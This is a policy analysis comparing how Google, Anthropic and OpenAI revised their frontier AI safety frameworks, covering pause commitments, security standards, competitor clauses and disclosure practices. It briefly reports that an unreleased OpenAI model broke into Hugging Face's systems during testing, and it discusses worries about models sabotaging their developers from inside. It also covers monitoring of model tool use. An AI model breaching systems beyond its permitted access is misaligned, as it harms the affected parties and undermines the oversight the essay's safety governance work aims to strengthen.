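The main criticism is that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. The reviewer wants Google to say when it would consult external experts, and notes that Anthropic has promised to seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google could also explain why it chose its thresholds and publish its view of the overall risk from its models.

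The review doesn't identify anything that Google loosened in version 3.1. It presents the new check on updated models as a gain in clarity, without mentioning the extra condition for a full reassessment. It also doesn't discuss the low-risk exemption or the switch to yearly reviews.

Those omissions make the review somewhat too favourable, but its verdict probably still holds. Zhu, who did look for loosened commitments, found that Google had loosened far fewer in this revision than it had strengthened or added. The omissions matter more for the complaint about accountability, which could have been harsher because the exemption and the extra condition both let Google decide more by itself.

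## The revision records of Anthropic and OpenAI compared with Google's

Anthropic and OpenAI both had safety policies before Google did. By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI had published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, and in August it said it was rewriting the framework. Like Google, both companies have replaced some fixed rules with judgment, but they had more to take back because their initial promises were firmer than Google's.

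### Anthropic's first revisions

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Google's first halt clause, published eight months later, was a weaker version of this promise.

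Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise but loosened the testing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason for nearly every change:

- Anthropic doubled the longest gap between full assessments from three months of post-training improvements to six, because the shorter gap left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The other trigger for an assessment, a fourfold rise in effective compute, stayed the same.
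- It dropped a sixfold safety buffer, because the science wasn't mature enough to predict the right size.
- It turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint, which triggers more testing but not stricter safeguards.
- It added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI research.

Google removed its own testing intervals and its autonomy threshold four months later. Anthropic's doubts about predicting a buffer probably applied to Google too, but Anthropic still kept an interval, though a longer one. Anthropic also continued to test for autonomy under its policy after deciding that the ability didn't justify stricter safeguards.

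With version 2.0, Anthropic (2026) published a list of times it had broken the letter of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

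Anthropic's three-day delay hardly matters, but the company could find and admit the lapse only because its rule contained a number. Google's promise to test "regularly" sets no deadline, so a similar delay would not break it. The episode also shows why companies come to dislike numbers, since Anthropic's honesty put a trivial failure on public record.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that thresholds don't fall into neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The older commitment had been useful because it made the company write some rules before it had a model they would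 restrict.

### The ASL-3 security change

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level.

Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees working for a very capable foreign state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". The policy defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill. They are people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

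Anthropic called the revision "minor" on its website. It explained in the changelog that the biological threat it was concerned about involved many people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights, and that the few employees capable of stealing them didn't add much risk. For AI research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

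Just after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, publicly accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the standard at the last minute so that the company could meet it. He doubted that the change was minor, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had the relevant access. He also pointed out that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop a dishonest engineer may also fail to stop the outside hackers whom ASL-3 still covers.

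The number of people with access makes a big difference. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account to a hacker, and that these chances are independent. With 20 people, the yearly chance of at least one such case is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

With 500 people it is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The change could be minor at a company with 20 such employees but serious at one with 500, though not every case would end in theft.

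Greenblatt also disputed Anthropic's reasons, arguing that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and then let it spread, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. Anthropic's comparison with jailbreaks doesn't address these points. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is more likely, but a company can't recover stolen weights the way it can fix a jailbreak.

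The timing looks worse than anything in Google's record, because Anthropic relaxed a requirement days before having to meet it. However, Anthropic disclosed the change, gave its reasons and published a marked-up copy of the policy. The weakened standard still required protection against staff without access to the weights, while Google recommended only SL2 for its own CBRN threshold, a level not designed to stop insiders. Greenblatt could make his criticism partly because Anthropic had set a higher standard and shown where it lowered that standard.

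### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risks from its models at an acceptable level whatever other companies do.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

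The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic itself plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to create a novel biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers have security roughly at RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and to help policymakers detect such threats early. This is candid, because readers can see how far the company's promise falls short of what it thinks safety would require. But Anthropic could keep every promise while running a risk that it considers too high.

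In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". He replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair reading of the text, but the old promise still had some value, because Anthropic could break it only by publicly changing its mind, which would have been embarrassing. Version 2.2 had also described the policy in its opening sentence as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so people had good reason to take it seriously.

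The collective-action argument is strongest for a long pause, because a company that stopped for two years would probably lose its best researchers and its influence. The argument is weaker for a delay of a month or two, which might be enough to finish a security upgrade. Anthropic could have kept a promise to make short pauses and given up only the promise to make open-ended ones.

The rewrite also came at a convenient time for Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but reported that this was becoming hard to rule out for its models. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the main risks from misaligned models. Google similarly redefined its CBRN threshold after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came close to it. In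 Anthropic's favour, it had disclosed the difficulty before the rewrite and had already promised sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the new policy contains the remaining promises to delay development or deployment. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research, and only in two situations:

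1. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until it does at least as well as they do.

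Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two competitors are close behind, one careful and one careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't safely ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. This is the most likely situation in a race between several companies. Even if both competitors are careful, Anthropic may not be able to get strong evidence of it, as acknowledged in the appendix.

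The appendix may still help. A competitor that wants Anthropic to slow down now knows what it must show, and the second promise works like an arms agreement that takes effect once everyone has joined. Google hasn't promised to do more if other companies' safeguards become strict.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic gave up its main promise but greatly increased what it has to publish. It must now issue a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and certain internal ones, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it finds that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on misalignment and a section on changes to the policy since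 the previous report.

Anthropic has also made it harder to excuse a risk by pointing to competitors. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report along with the chief executive. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. Google allows the same kind of argument without either condition.

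An outside organisation is supposed to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Anthropic must also get outside review of a Risk Report if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated public goals, which the company says are not "hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026 the company finished an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons filters, almost three months early. Dates make the goals checkable, but a company that grades itself has an incentive to choose goals it can reach.

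Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026, mostly with small changes. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed guaranteed access to completely unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

The threshold for automating AI research gave Anthropic more trouble. One way to reach it is for AI to double the overall rate of progress, which Anthropic explains with an example. If progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, a year at double speed has to deliver two years' worth:

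9 × 9 = 81

In July Anthropic clarified that its threshold isn't reached if AI only offsets a slowdown in research. For example, if progress would have slowed to a third of its normal rate without AI, and AI triples it, the overall rate is back to normal. Anthropic argued that such a trend might continue without speeding up, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. A model could therefore have a dramatic effect on research without counting as critical. But readers know exactly where Anthropic drew the line and why, which isn't true of Google's threshold of "substantially" faster progress.

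### OpenAI's beta and version 2

OpenAI released the Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and called it "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). It covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

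OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI dropped persuasion and moved autonomy, nuclear weapons and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects. It also removed the low and medium capability grades. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level.

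Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, contrasted OpenAI's earlier refusal to release anything above medium risk with its new willingness to release a high-risk model. The real change was smaller than this suggests, because a dangerous model with excellent safeguards could pass under either version. Under the beta, OpenAI graded the risk left after safeguards, while under version 2 it grades what the model can do and then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

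Dropping persuasion was a clearer loss. OpenAI argued that persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that it could handle them through its usage rules and monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found this unconvincing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepted that society has to provide part of the response but denied that this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the beta's Critical threshold, a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their interests. It is hard to see why such a model couldn't cause severe harm. Google added its manipulation threshold five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

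The most controversial addition was a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. But it must first:

- rigorously confirm that this has happened
- assess that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledge the change
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

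This weakened OpenAI's framework, because the beta had no such exception. But OpenAI's conditions are much stricter than Google's. Google can count a rival's weak safeguards in favour of a release without telling anyone, and its framework doesn't require it to keep its own safeguards stronger than that rival's.

Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised version 2 for its clearer structure and for covering misaligned models inside the company, which the beta had barely mentioned. It objected that OpenAI didn't specify how confident it had to be in its safeguards, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same criticism applies to Google's "acceptable level" of risk.

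OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a "sharper focus" and "stronger requirements". The similarity to Google's "sharpened" thresholds is probably a coincidence, but both companies were presenting a narrower list of dangers as an improvement. OpenAI included an appendix listing changes, a year before Google published its first itemised changelog. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the appendix did not mention that OpenAI had dropped its promise to test fine-tuned versions of models.

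### Astra and OpenAI's next framework

OpenAI's halt rule got its first serious test in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Separately, another unreleased OpenAI model had, during testing, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

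OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It put its largest planned run on hold and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met new security requirements. It also introduced monitoring for all uses of Astra with tools, which required roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

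The rule clearly affected what OpenAI did, although work on Astra didn't stop completely. Some training and testing continued once it met new requirements, which OpenAI had written after discovering the danger. OpenAI arguably should have specified those requirements already, since it had defined the Critical level years earlier. Still, the rule barred staff from continuing as before, and Google's framework has contained no such rule since September 2025.

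OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The break-in also weakens Google's case for requiring no special deployment safeguards for internal use at the cyber CCL, because the model did the damage before anyone outside OpenAI had access to it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Google's security rules and its stealth threshold might cover a similar model, but only if staff tested it in time. Google has no fixed date for testing before internal use.

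Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to turn this into rules. If OpenAI adopts the idea, it will need a written argument at a stage where Google's framework doesn't require one. But the rewrite could also remove the halt rule soon after that rule first became inconvenient.

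### Separate documents for the law

Unlike Google, Anthropic and OpenAI keep their voluntary promises and their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic says it wants the RSP to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it deals with laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 in other documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices comply with California's law and the European code, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

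Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally required document lets a company make ambitious promises without turning each sentence into a possible legal violation, and add legally required detail without burying the main rules. But the document the public knows best may not be the one a regulator enforces. If Anthropic loosened the RSP, its legal duties might not change, and if it broke a promise found only in the RSP, California might have no case. A change to Google's single framework is harder to keep from regulators.

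The legal documents can also restore something a company has dropped elsewhere. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but a year later its *Frontier Governance Framework* included a section on harmful manipulation. The European code lists manipulation among the risks signatories must assess, which probably explains OpenAI's section and may help explain why Google added its threshold when it did.

### The three records compared

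| Point | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds added | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; deceptive models; a lower tier for CBRN | AI research; help for state weapons programmes; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Self-improving AI as a category of its own |
| Thresholds dropped | Autonomy; biology experts; automated cyberattacks | Autonomy (first reduced to a checkpoint); nuclear and radiological weapons in version 3 | Persuasion; autonomy, nuclear and radiological weapons moved to research |
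| If safeguards aren't ready | 2024: pause or use other protocols. Now: no release without approval, and no explicit pause in training | Until 2026: pause. Now: delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | No release at High. At Critical, halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
| Competitors | Their weaker safeguards can support a release or a lower security level | Can justify going ahead, with approval by the board and Trust if this matters greatly | Can justify lower requirements, under four conditions including public notice |
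| Internal use | Approval for high-risk uses at the research and stealth thresholds | Public analysis of some internal models | Safeguards in development at Critical; wider monitoring since August 2026 |
| Explaining changes | Blog posts and footnotes, then a changelog in 2026 | Changelog with reasons; marked-up copies of some versions | Announcement and change appendix |

Google's record on coverage is the best of the three companies. It extended its biological threshold to all CBRN weapons, while the other two narrowed theirs to biological and chemical weapons. The thresholds in Anthropic's current policy also don't cover cyberattacks or manipulation, partly because Anthropic reserves the policy for the worst catastrophes and handles other harms elsewhere.

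The three companies' rules about competitors differ most in how they handle unclear facts. OpenAI must confirm that a competitor has weaker safeguards before it can loosen its own, so its rules stay strict when it can't tell. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence, and without that it is free to continue. Google's reviewers must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework has no default for cases where they don't know how good a competitor's safeguards are. Companies keep many of their safeguards secret, so such uncertainty will be normal, which makes OpenAI's rule the strongest of the three.

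In the Heron example, the model is two months from the end of training and about to reach the threshold for fully automating AI research, but its security needs five more months of work. Before 2026, Anthropic's RSP would have required the company to pause. Anthropic now has to delay only if it has a clear lead or all its competitors can show strong safety measures. OpenAI would have to halt once Heron reached the Critical level, at least under version 2 of its framework. Google's framework doesn't explicitly require training to stop.

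A company's conduct can also differ from its written policy. Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In an essay published the same day, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also described a delay of at least six weeks to the training of the next model (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to manage the risks.

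Those delays suggest that Anthropic takes the danger seriously and show that a short unilateral pause was possible after all. But a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and could use it to make some of this conduct a rule.

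Anthropic openly withdrew a firm promise to pause, and Google never made one, so the two companies are hard to rank. Anthropic's commitment probably did some good while it lasted. The company credits its earlier policy with forcing it to make progress, and its staff had to prepare ASL-3 safeguards before they could release a model that might need them. A softer promise might not have had that effect. But people who supported Anthropic because of the commitment have a complaint they couldn't make against Google, and other developers may have learned that companies drop such promises when they become burdensome.

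Judged only by how its commitments changed, Anthropic has the worst record of the three on pausing, because it gave up the most. Its remaining policy is still stronger than Google's on disclosure and outside review. It is weaker on approval before release, because Google requires a finding that the risk is acceptable, while Anthropic can proceed despite a high risk if it explains why the benefits justify it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) holds that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still not be good enough. Google retreated less from its halt clause, but it deserves less credit for this than it might seem to, because the clause was softer to begin with and Google never announced that it had weakened it.

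Anthropic has explained its changes best, though incompletely. Its website offers marked-up copies for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for versions 2.0 or 3.0, which changed much more. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, so a list of the old commitments and what became of each would have been more useful. By Zhu's strict measure, Anthropic and OpenAI did not fully announce 56 to 67% of the changes in their major revisions, compared with 75% for Google's version 3.0 and 48% for its version 3.1. Anthropic's advantage is that it published its reasons for changes such as excluding insiders from ASL-3 and no longer promising to pause, so readers can dispute them. Google published no argument for weakening its halt clause.
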